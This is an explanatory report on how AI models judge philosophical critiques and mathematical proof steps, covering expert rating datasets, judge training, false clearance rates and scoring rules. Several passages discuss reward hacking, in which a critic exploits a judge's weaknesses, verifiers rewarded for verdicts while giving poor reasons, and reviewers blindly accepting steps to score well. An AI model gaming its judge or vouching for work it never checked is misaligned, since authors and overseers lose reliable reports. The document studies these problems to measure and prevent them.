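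This is defensible if the purpose is to measure how much a critique weakens a position, since two good objections weaken it more than one. But training a critic to maximize the overall rating would give it only a weak reason to leave out doubtful objections. The single-issue rating is also only a rough measure of scope, because a critique can discuss one issue throughout and still leave its exact target unclear.

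### A narrow objection to the wrong premise

Another example in the dataset shows that an objection can have the form of a precise criticism and still be wrong. It concerns the view, usually traced to David Hume, that purely descriptive premises can't establish a moral conclusion. The position claims to refute this view with a short argument:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
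2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The position is that both premises are descriptive, because one is a report of what somebody believes and the other is a claim that this person's beliefs are true. According to one critique, the argument is valid but premise 1 already contains an "ought". All three experts gave this critique the best possible ratings for being clear, keeping to one issue and having no dead weight, and a centrality of 1. But they rated its strength between 0 and 0.1, and its overall quality at 0, 0 and 0.05.

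The objection fails because premise 1 is only about what someone believes. A person who thinks nobody has any moral obligations could still accept that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie has one. The word "ought" appears in the premise only as part of what she believes.

A second critique begins with the same sentence and also accepts the argument's validity, but it disputes premise 2. For the argument to work, that premise has to imply that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. That is a moral claim, so the argument does have a moral premise. The experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0.95, 1 and 1.

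Both critics conclude that the argument does not derive an "ought" from an "is", and the experts evidently agree. The critics disagree about which premise is at fault, but a reviewer trained only on verdicts would get the same reward for either critique. Both critics also concede that the argument is valid, so that concession doesn't distinguish their critiques.

Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, rated the first critique at 0.9 for strength, 1 for correctness and 0.9 overall. It called the critique focused and precise, and argued that the premise "smuggles in normative content" through the content of the belief. Cooper and colleagues list this among the model's largest mistakes on the dataset, but consider it a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a conclusion without much thought. Giving models worked examples prevented some of these mistakes. Another remedy might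 be to require a critic who claims that premise 1 is a moral claim to explain why someone who rejects all moral claims can't accept it. The critic would probably notice that such a person can accept it.

In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) found similar leniency in a newer model. They had language models write counterexamples to definitions of everyday concepts, a very narrow kind of objection. Five people with training in philosophy or linguistics rated 60 counterexamples by Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they judged 32% valid, while the model judged 60% valid. In 96 of the 108 cases where a person and the model disagreed, the model had accepted a counterexample that the person rejected.

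Some counterexamples were clearly good. The model challenged the definition of a game as "an activity done for fun" by describing a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game, and everyone accepted it. A later definition required a game to have rules, and the model objected that children's make-believe has none. Four of the five people replied that make-believe without rules isn't a game. Opus 4.5 accepted the counterexample, partly on the grounds that psychologists and game theorists call such play a game. An appeal to authority like this adds nothing to an objection's strength under Cooper and colleagues' rubric.

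Accepting bad counterexamples causes problems because someone then changes the definition to accommodate them. When three models took turns attacking and repairing definitions for 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. The definitions' accuracy, as rated by Opus 4.5, stopped improving after about two rounds.

### How far experts agree

Ratings can serve as a standard only if experts broadly agree on them. Cooper and colleagues tested for such agreement on 52 critiques. Four people rated all of them, and two others rated some. The raters first worked independently, then discussed their disagreements in seven to eight hours of meetings. They were to change a rating only because of an argument about the critique itself, not because the others disagreed.

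By the loss above, the raters' first ratings differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127, and their ratings after the discussions differed by 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5, the best model tested in 2025, differed by 0.169. This comparison favors the raters, because their own ratings are part of the average. But Oesterheld was also closer than GPT-5 to Cooper's first ratings on the 209 critiques that both researchers rated, with a loss of 0.139 compared with 0.208 for GPT-5.

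Much of the improvement may have come from careful rereading rather than discussion. Before seeing anyone else's ratings, Cooper went back over nearly all of her own, and this alone reduced her distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077.

Most large disagreements arose because the raters read the position or the critique differently, or because they disagreed about how much detail a refutation needs. Discussion usually brought their ratings within 0.3 of one another. In one case they largely agreed on a critique's strength even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was true, which is good evidence for the idea behind the dataset.

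Three disagreements remained large. One was about the position that only interference by other people can make someone unfree, so poverty can't. The critic compares a person born without legs to a person whose government removed their legs at birth, and says it is strange to call only the second one unfree to walk. The four ratings of the critique's strength ranged from 0.30 to 0.83, apparently because the raters differed on how compelling the comparison was. Another was about a proposal to give every district the same ethnic mix, by relocating households if necessary. The critic replies that people have a right to choose where they live. The raters disagreed about whether anyone proposing this must already have considered that right and judged the plan worthwhile anyway. The overall ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

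Raters agreed less in Drucker and Mahowald's study. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of raters scored between 0.10 and 0.38 on whether a counterexample was valid. The raters of conceptual arguments probably agreed more partly because they had a long rubric and had worked together. But a shared rubric can make experts consistent without making them right, and a different group might have agreed on different ratings. Cooper, a philosopher, rated nearly everything, so a model trained on the dataset mostly learns to predict her judgment, with some corrections from her colleagues.

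Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions by August 2026. They estimate that an ideal judge would score about 85 on a scale where 100 means a perfect match with the experts' overall ratings, because those ratings contain some noise. The best models still scored well below that. The researchers want to measure this ability because much AI safety work depends on arguments that nobody can check by experiment.

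### Training a judge on the ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a 2026 experiment that used the ratings to train a model rather than test one. The model was Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model much smaller than the leading ones. The resulting judge assesses objections rather than positions, which is similar to a meta-verifier's job.

The judge is a model that takes a position and a critique and outputs a single digit from 0 to 9, without reasoning first. The rating is the average of the digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model gives 50% to 6 and 50% to 7, the rating is 6.5. This method takes little compute and gives the same rating every time. It also suits the data, because the experts left many ratings but few written explanations that could teach a model to reason.

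The researchers trained the model to match a bell curve centered on the expert's rating, so that training penalizes small errors less than large ones. Training on the average alone would have let the model predict a middling rating by splitting its probability between 0 and 9.

They scored the judge on pairs of critiques of the same position. If the judge ranks a pair in the wrong order, its error is the difference between the expert's two ratings. Preferring the critique of premise 1 to the critique of premise 2 in Aunt Dahlia's argument would be an error of nearly 1 point, while reversing critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 would be an error of 0.02.

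The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five different ways, and the judge improved on the test critiques every time. On average, training closed about half of the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8, which reasoned before each rating and gave three ratings per critique. The researchers tried longer training on one split, where the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes through the data and to 0.053 after twelve, although the longer run used only 262 critiques.

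Most of the gain came from recognizing bad critiques. The table covers critiques in one test set that the expert rated 0.1 or lower.

| Bad critiques written by | Number | Rated 0.9 or higher before training | Rated 0.9 or higher after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 58 | 29% | 0% |
| People | 42 | 10% | 0% |

The original model gave bad model-written critiques an average rating of 0.72, and may have mistaken fluent, confident prose for a good argument. The selection of critiques probably contributed, because the researchers deliberately looked for model-written ones that AI judges disagreed on or rated highly. The table also has no matching figure for good critiques, so part of the fall to 0% could come from the judge giving fewer high ratings overall. That would not explain the better rankings, since lowering every rating equally leaves the order unchanged.

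A judge could also improve by learning to distrust the style of language models. Cooper and colleagues had warned of this because model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, while the long ones the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong. To test for this, the researchers in the judge experiment had the critiques reworded and translated into Mandarin. The trained judge gave the reworded versions nearly the same ratings and kept its advantage over the original model. In Mandarin it did worse than the original model in two of the five divisions, but the longer training run cut the Mandarin error from 0.098 to 0.055.

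The gain therefore doesn't depend on exact wording, but it could still depend on cues that survive rewording, such as how many points a critique contains or how general they are. A harder test, based on the two critiques of Aunt Dahlia's argument, would leave the wording almost unchanged but move the objection from a faulty premise to a sound one. A judge that follows the argument should then rate the critique much lower, while the rating from a judge that relies on the form of the objection should barely change.

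### Training a critic against the judge

The researchers have not yet used the judge to train a model that writes critiques. They call this a natural next step and expect reward hacking, in which the critic learns to exploit the judge's weaknesses, to be a major challenge. Verifiers rewarded only for verdicts learned to earn reward while giving poor reasons, and a critic could do the same. The judge has seen only a few hundred critiques, and training would push the critic toward kinds it has never seen. The judge also returns only a number, so developers would have little to inspect.

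The closest evidence comes from moral arguments. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. For each dilemma and each of five ethical theories, the model wrote eight arguments, compared the quality of every pair, and was rewarded for the arguments that won. The model was a reasonable judge to begin with. On a separate collection of arguments, it agreed with human raters on 78.5% of the pairs for which it gave a consistent answer.

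Training made the model more decisive. On ambiguous moral choices, it changed its answer 6.6% of the time when the researchers reversed the order of the options, down from 14.3%. Its arguments used "must" and "should" more often, which the training rewarded. But its moral judgment did not improve. It sided with the narrator about as often as before, and its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

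The planned experiment would differ in important ways: the judge would stay fixed and would have learned from experts, and the critic would write objections rather than moral advice. Still, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues show that a judge can agree with people about which of two arguments is better but teach a model mainly to sound more definite. A critic that learned to do this would write more objections like the one to premise 1.

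The choice of reward could also discourage narrow objections. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* compares three rewards for critics of writing that has no answer key, all of which rely on a model's judgment. The first is the average of six scores for the critique, including specificity, faithfulness and comprehensiveness. A critic that limits itself to the one flaw it can defend would lose marks for comprehensiveness. The second reward depends only on whether a judge prefers the revised text. The third depends on both the revised text and the critique, including whether the critique identified a real weakness.

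As with DeepSeek's verifier, experts would therefore need to compare critiques from before and after training without knowing which are which. They should rate correctness separately from centrality and strength, because the product would not reveal a critic that had learned to surround one good objection with several bad ones. A cheaper method from Cooper and colleagues could supplement the experts. They show a model the rated critiques of a position and have it rate a new one, which they report works fairly well. This model should not be the judge that supplied the reward.

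## Stating and scoring what is not disputed

Both critics of Aunt Dahlia's argument correctly conceded that it was valid. A mistaken concession can discourage the author from looking where the fault is. The single-issue rating would not detect this mistake, since a critique can keep to one issue and still be wrong about everything it concedes. Researchers have studied concessions less than any other part of an objection. None of the studies cited here scores what a written review accepts separately from what the reviewer never examined.

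### What silence leaves open

Suppose a reviewer of a ten-step argument says only that step 4 is wrong. The reviewer may have checked the other nine steps and found them sound, or it may have stopped reading. In any review, the reviewer either disputes a claim, checks and accepts it, or doesn't examine it. If the reviewer doesn't mention a claim, the author can't tell whether the reviewer accepted it or never examined it.

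DeepCritic, which Yang and colleagues trained to examine a solution one step at a time, stops at the first step it marks as wrong. If its answer for a ten-step solution is "4", it has accepted steps 1 to 3 and has not judged any step after 4. A critic that read to the end and found a fault only in step 4 would give the same answer. The solution's author might reasonably trust steps 5 to 10 in the second case but not in the first, and can't tell from the number alone which case applies.

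Training data can also fail to distinguish these states. PRM800K's labelers could mark a step as neutral, and Yang and colleagues counted those steps as correct. In AdvancedMathBench, the experts did not have to record errors after the first fatal one. An unmarked step after that error may therefore be sound or wrong, and a program that treated it as sound could reward a reviewer for accepting a mistake.

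In the same benchmark, Kong and colleagues' prompts tell a model writing a proof to state clearly when it is unsure about a step. A model reviewing a proof must give an assessment, a list of errors and the number of the first wrong step, but the form has no place to list steps the model did not check.

When a reviewer examines a step but can't decide whether it is correct, the step should be scored as unexamined, because someone else still has to check it. But the reviewer should note that they examined it and couldn't decide, since such a step is a good place for the author to start checking.

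### How a defendant has to answer

In federal civil cases in the United States, a defendant who disputes only part of an allegation must admit what is true and deny only the rest. This requirement comes from Rule 8(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, as printed in the University of Iowa's *Title III. Pleadings and Motions (Rules 7-16)*. The plaintiff sets out allegations in numbered paragraphs, and the defendant can admit an allegation, deny it, or state that the defendant lacks enough knowledge or information to form a belief about it. Only a defendant who intends in good faith to dispute the whole complaint, including the court's jurisdiction, may deny it all at once.

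The full objection to the claim that 12 always divides n³ − n already follows this rule, since it covers only the values of n for which the claim is false.

*Zielinski v. Philadelphia Piers* (1956) shows the harm a blanket denial can do. Frank Zielinski was hurt in February 1953 when two forklifts collided on a pier. He sued Philadelphia Piers, and one paragraph of his complaint alleged that the company owned the other forklift, that its employees were operating it, that they were careless, and that it struck him. The company denied the whole paragraph. It did own the forklift, but it had sold its freight business to Carload Contractors more than a year before the accident. The driver had moved to the new firm's payroll, apparently without realizing it, and testified that he still worked for Philadelphia Piers. Zielinski learned of the sale in September 1955, seven months after the deadline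 for suing Carload Contractors.

Van Dusen held that the denial was ineffective. He wrote that admitting some parts of the paragraph and denying others "would have warned plaintiff that he had sued the wrong defendant." He also based his ruling on the company's inaccurate statements later in the case. His opinion quotes an earlier Pennsylvania ruling that a general denial is "quite truthful, if but a fraction of the allegations answered were incorrect." Similarly, the verdict "this proof is incorrect" is true even if only a small part of the proof is wrong.

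Under Rule 8(b), a defendant who pleads a lack of knowledge makes the plaintiff prove the allegation, as a denial would, but does not claim that the allegation is false. In *Salata v. City of Berwyn* (2009), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, lawyers for two police officers pleaded a lack of knowledge and then added "and therefore denies same." Judge Milton Shadur called it "oxymoronic" to deny an allegation while claiming to know too little to form a belief about it. He struck the entire answer, partly for other defects, and fined the lawyers $100. An AI reviewer makes the same mistake if it reports a step as wrong because it could not verify it. The author should still have to check the step, but the step should not count as a fault.

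The legal model needs to be changed before it suits reviews. Under Rule 8(b), an allegation that the defendant fails to deny generally counts as admitted. Defendants therefore have a strong reason to answer everything, because silence can lose them the case. An AI reviewer loses nothing by staying silent, so its silence should count as "not examined". It would then get credit for accepting a step only if it said it had checked that step.

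The other change is that a reviewer's acceptance should only be evidence, which the author or a later reviewer can overturn. A legal admission settles a point for the purposes of the case, whether or not it is true. Van Dusen ordered that the jury be told, as an admitted fact, that the driver worked for Philadelphia Piers, although he did not.

Defendants could also try to avoid work by pleading ignorance of every allegation. Rule 11 limits this by requiring the lawyer who signs an answer to make a reasonable inquiry first. A reviewer that may answer "not examined" needs a similar limit, which is one reason to measure how much of a submission it examines.

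### Steps that follow from a false step

A defendant can also argue that the plaintiff should lose even if the allegations are true, for instance because the deadline for suing has passed. Shadur notes in his ruling that the allegations are accepted as true for the purposes of such a defense. Reviewers similarly need to provisionally accept a mistake when they judge the steps that depend on it.

In the earlier solution about the 30 m by 40 m field, step 4 wrongly gives the diagonal as 60 m. The conclusion in step 5, that a 55 m rope is too short, follows from step 4 but is false. The conclusion in step 2, that 130 m of fencing is too short, is true and follows from step 1, even though the perimeter in step 1 is wrong. A reviewer limited to "right" and "wrong" can't describe either step properly. With a conditional acceptance, it can write, "Step 5 follows from step 4." The author then knows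 that the comparison was sound and only needs repeating with the correct diagonal.

Barkallah and colleagues build conditional acceptance into their method by having the reviewer check each module of a proof on the assumption that the modules it relies on are correct. When a module uses an earlier lemma, the reviewer must also check that the module has first established the lemma's premises. Otherwise, the reviewer could accept a module that applies a true lemma to a case the lemma does not cover.

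A program could use their record of which modules depend on which to work out the status of each conditionally accepted step. If the reviewer disputes step 4 and accepts step 5 on the condition that step 4 holds, the program marks step 5 as unproved. If the author repairs step 4 without changing its conclusion, step 5 becomes accepted without another review. If the conclusion changes, as it does here, someone has to check step 5 again. Huang and Yang's verifier also treats the disputed step as correct when checking later steps if the problem is a justification gap, but after a critical error it skips the steps that depend on it.

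A conditional acceptance has to be about the reasoning the author gave. Otherwise, a reviewer could "accept" nonsense on the condition that an impossible step was true, because in formal logic any statement follows from a contradiction.

Existing benchmarks make these conditional acceptances hard to score. The strict labels of Pandit and colleagues give no credit for correct work based on an earlier mistake, so a reviewer that accepted step 5 conditionally would be scored as wrong. A fair test needs one label for whether each step follows from the steps it uses and another for whether its claim is true.

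### A scorecard for one argument

The scorecard below combines existing measures in a way that none of the studies cited here has tested. It applies to a ten-step argument in which only steps 4 and 8 are wrong. Precision and recall have their usual meanings. The false clearance rate is the share of accepted steps that are wrong, and coverage is the share of all steps that the reviewer either disputes or accepts. (Barkallah and colleagues instead use "coverage" to mean the share of flawed proofs in which a verifier finds every error.) The last column is the share of sound steps that the reviewer accepts.

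| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | False clearance | Coverage | Sound steps accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disputes 4 and 6, accepts 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/5 | 7/10 | 4/8 |
| B disputes all ten | 1/5 | 1 | None accepted | 1 | 0 |
| C disputes 4 and says nothing else | 1 | 1/2 | None accepted | 1/10 | 0 |
| D disputes 4 and accepts the other nine | 1 | 1/2 | 1/9 | 1 | 1 |

Reviewer B gets perfect recall and coverage by rejecting everything, and Reviewer C gets perfect precision by making one safe objection. Neither accepts anything, so neither can make a false clearance, but the last column shows the weakness of both.

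A and C have the same recall, since each found one of the two errors, but they lead the author to check different steps. If the author takes C's silence to mean "not examined", they will check the remaining nine steps and may well find the error in step 8. An author who trusts A will check only steps 4 and 6, which A disputed, and steps 7, 9 and 10, which A left unexamined. This saves them from checking the other five steps, but they will miss the error in step 8, which is one of those five.

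D has the best row in the table, but it might have accepted nine steps without reading any of them. One of the nine steps it did not dispute is wrong, so blindly accepting all nine would also give a false clearance rate of 1/9. A reviewer's rate is impressive only if it is well below the rate for blind acceptance. A did badly by that standard, because its rate was 1/5 and blindly accepting the eight steps it did not dispute would have given 1/8. Five acceptances are far too few to judge a reviewer, though. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of a reviewer's acceptances are false would take about 300 accepted steps with no errors.

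Coverage counts every step equally, so a reviewer could raise it by accepting definitions and simple arithmetic while leaving the hardest step unexamined. One remedy is to weight each step by how many later steps depend on it. The scorecard also doesn't measure whether the reviewer identified the right fault in step 4, which needs a separate check.

### False clearances in published results

Step-level benchmarks contain enough information to estimate false clearance, even though their designers did not report it. Pandit and colleagues had models answer yes or no for each of the 1,860 steps in Hard2Verify. They published the average of two rates, the share of sound steps accepted and the share of wrong steps rejected, and also the harmonic mean of the two. If the average is A and the harmonic mean is H, the two rates are

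A ± √(A² − A × H)

For the models below, other results in the paper show which rate is higher. The table gives the resulting estimates in percent.

| Model | Sound steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | False clearance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | 21 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98 | 56 | 29 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 97 | 63 | 32 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98 | 90 | 40 |
| Accepting every step | 100 | 100 | 42 |

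Nearly three in ten of the steps that Claude Sonnet 4 accepted were wrong. The steps that Llama-3.3-70B accepted were wrong about as often as steps in general, so its acceptance was almost no evidence that a step was correct. All of these models are old, and current ones would probably do better.

These rates also overstate the problem because the benchmark counts a valid inference from a wrong step as wrong. Some of the false clearances may be steps that a reviewer could properly have accepted on the condition that the earlier step was correct. Because the models had to answer yes or no, an acceptance may mean that the model checked the step, or only that it noticed nothing wrong.

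The rate of false acceptances was much lower in the training data for DeepCritic. In the first round of critiques, a 72-billion-parameter model accepted 22,968 sound steps and 565 wrong ones, so 2.4% of its acceptances were false. Accepting every step would have made that about 15%, because far fewer of the steps were wrong than in Hard2Verify. But Yang and colleagues had discarded every solution in which the model's second-round judgments disagreed with the human labels. This removed the wrong steps that the model accepted both times, so the true rate must have been higher.

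The data for a more direct test may already exist. Kong and colleagues asked their experts to summarize which parts of each proof are correct and which fail. Their scoring compares a review only with the errors, and gives full marks to a review that correctly accepts a valid proof. Someone could ask models to list the parts of a flawed proof that they accept, then compare the lists with the experts' comments. The comments would need checking first, since the experts wrote them to explain verdicts and may not have mentioned every sound step.

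### Labels, planted errors and matched pairs

The most direct way to train a reviewer to accept steps carefully is to label every step and reward the reviewer for each correct judgment. This takes a lot of expert time. Hard2Verify required more than 500 hours of expert work, or at least 16 minutes per step, and each step has only one label. LeanPRM's automatic labels take less work, but they penalize correct acceptances after the first error. A meta-verifier that ignores a review's positive remarks, as DeepSeek's does, provides no signal about acceptances.

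Planting errors is cheaper, and a researcher can aim them at the places a reviewer has vouched for:

1. The reviewer reads an argument and lists the steps it accepts.
2. The researcher makes a copy in which one of those steps is wrong, and changes the rest of the text to agree with it.
3. A fresh run of the reviewer reads the copy.
4. If it accepts the altered step too, its first acceptance was poor evidence that it had checked anything.

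Suppose a reviewer accepts 50 steps, and a researcher then plants an error in each of them, one at a time. If the reviewer still accepts 20 of the altered steps, it misses 40% of the planted errors. If 10% of the steps in ordinary work are wrong, and the reviewer accepts 90% of the sound ones, its false clearance rate (the share of accepted steps that are wrong) would be 0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9), or about 4.7%. This assumes that natural errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, which is often untrue.

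Step 2 is the hard part, because any leftover contradiction with the rest of the text would reveal the error. The test also needs copies with harmless wording changes, to check that the reviewer isn't just objecting to anything that looks edited. None of the studies cited here plants errors specifically in steps that a reviewer has accepted.

With matched pairs, the reviewer earns a reward only for judging both versions of a step correctly. For example, in one copy of the proof that 6 divides n³ − n, the step could be that *at least* one of the three factors is even, and in the other, that *exactly* one is. The reviewer has to accept the first version and dispute the second. A reviewer that accepts everything or rejects everything earns nothing, and one that guesses at random succeeds a quarter of the time.

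Kong and colleagues came close to this when they added repaired versions of flawed proofs to their training data, which made their verifier much more likely to accept valid proofs. However, a repaired proof may differ from the original in several places. They also rewarded the verifier for each proof separately, so it could earn reward without judging both the flawed proof and its repaired version correctly.

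A pair can also consist of two reviews of the same argument. Zhou and colleagues had a verifier review flawed solutions 16 times each, and kept the solutions for which at least one run accepted every step and at least one other correctly identified the first error. They used the difference between the two kinds of run to adjust the verifier's strictness, but the same pairs could serve as training examples of a false acceptance and a correct objection. The pairs also show that a single review can accept a flawed solution even when the verifier is able to find the error.

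Zhou and colleagues first estimated whether the whole solution was likely to be correct, then made the verifier stricter or more lenient accordingly. This gave better results than uniform strictness. The verifier could still only accept or reject a step, not leave it undecided.

### Making "not examined" worth saying

If a test demands a yes or no for every step and counts the correct answers, a reviewer does best by accepting any step it thinks is more likely right than wrong. It has no reason to distinguish a step it has checked from one it would bet on at 51%. A different scoring rule can change this. Suppose a reviewer earns 1 point for accepting a sound step, loses c points for accepting a wrong one, and gets 0 for answering "not examined". If p is the probability that the step is sound, accepting it is worth

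p − (1 − p) × c

on average, which is positive only when p is greater than c / (1 + c). With c = 9, the reviewer should accept a step only if it is more than 90% sure.

A developer can set c by dividing the time a false acceptance wastes by the time a sound one saves. If a sound acceptance saves the author 10 minutes of checking and a false one wastes 190 minutes later, c is 19 and the threshold is 95%. Under this rule, reviewer A in the scorecard would get 4 points for its sound acceptances and lose 19 for step 8, for a total of −15. It would have scored 4 if it had left step 8 unexamined.

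The rule has a loophole when errors are rare. If 2% of steps are wrong and c is 19, a reviewer that accepts everything without reading it scores 0.98 − 0.02 × 19 = 0.6 points per step. Its confidence is justified, because any given step is 98% likely to be sound. The developer could raise c above 49, so that blind acceptance loses points, or plant more errors in the training data. More errors would make the reviewer read carefully but could also make it too suspicious of ordinary work. The reviewer would therefore need testing on arguments with a realistic share of mistakes.

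"Not examined" should earn nothing, since even a small reward would let a reviewer collect points without doing any work. Correct objections need a separate reward, or the reviewer might look only for steps that are safe to accept. If c is very high, the reviewer may stop accepting anything difficult, and a fall in weighted coverage would reveal this.

Several systems already allow a third answer. FaithSieve can return "inconclusive" and the verifier that Marro and colleagues describe can return "unresolved", but their designers use these answers to reach a final judgment and don't score whether the reviewer was right to abstain. Having the option doesn't ensure that a model will use it. In Yue and Qu's geometry test, GPT-5.4 could say it was uncertain about a derivation, but did so for only two of the 195 that ended in the right answer.
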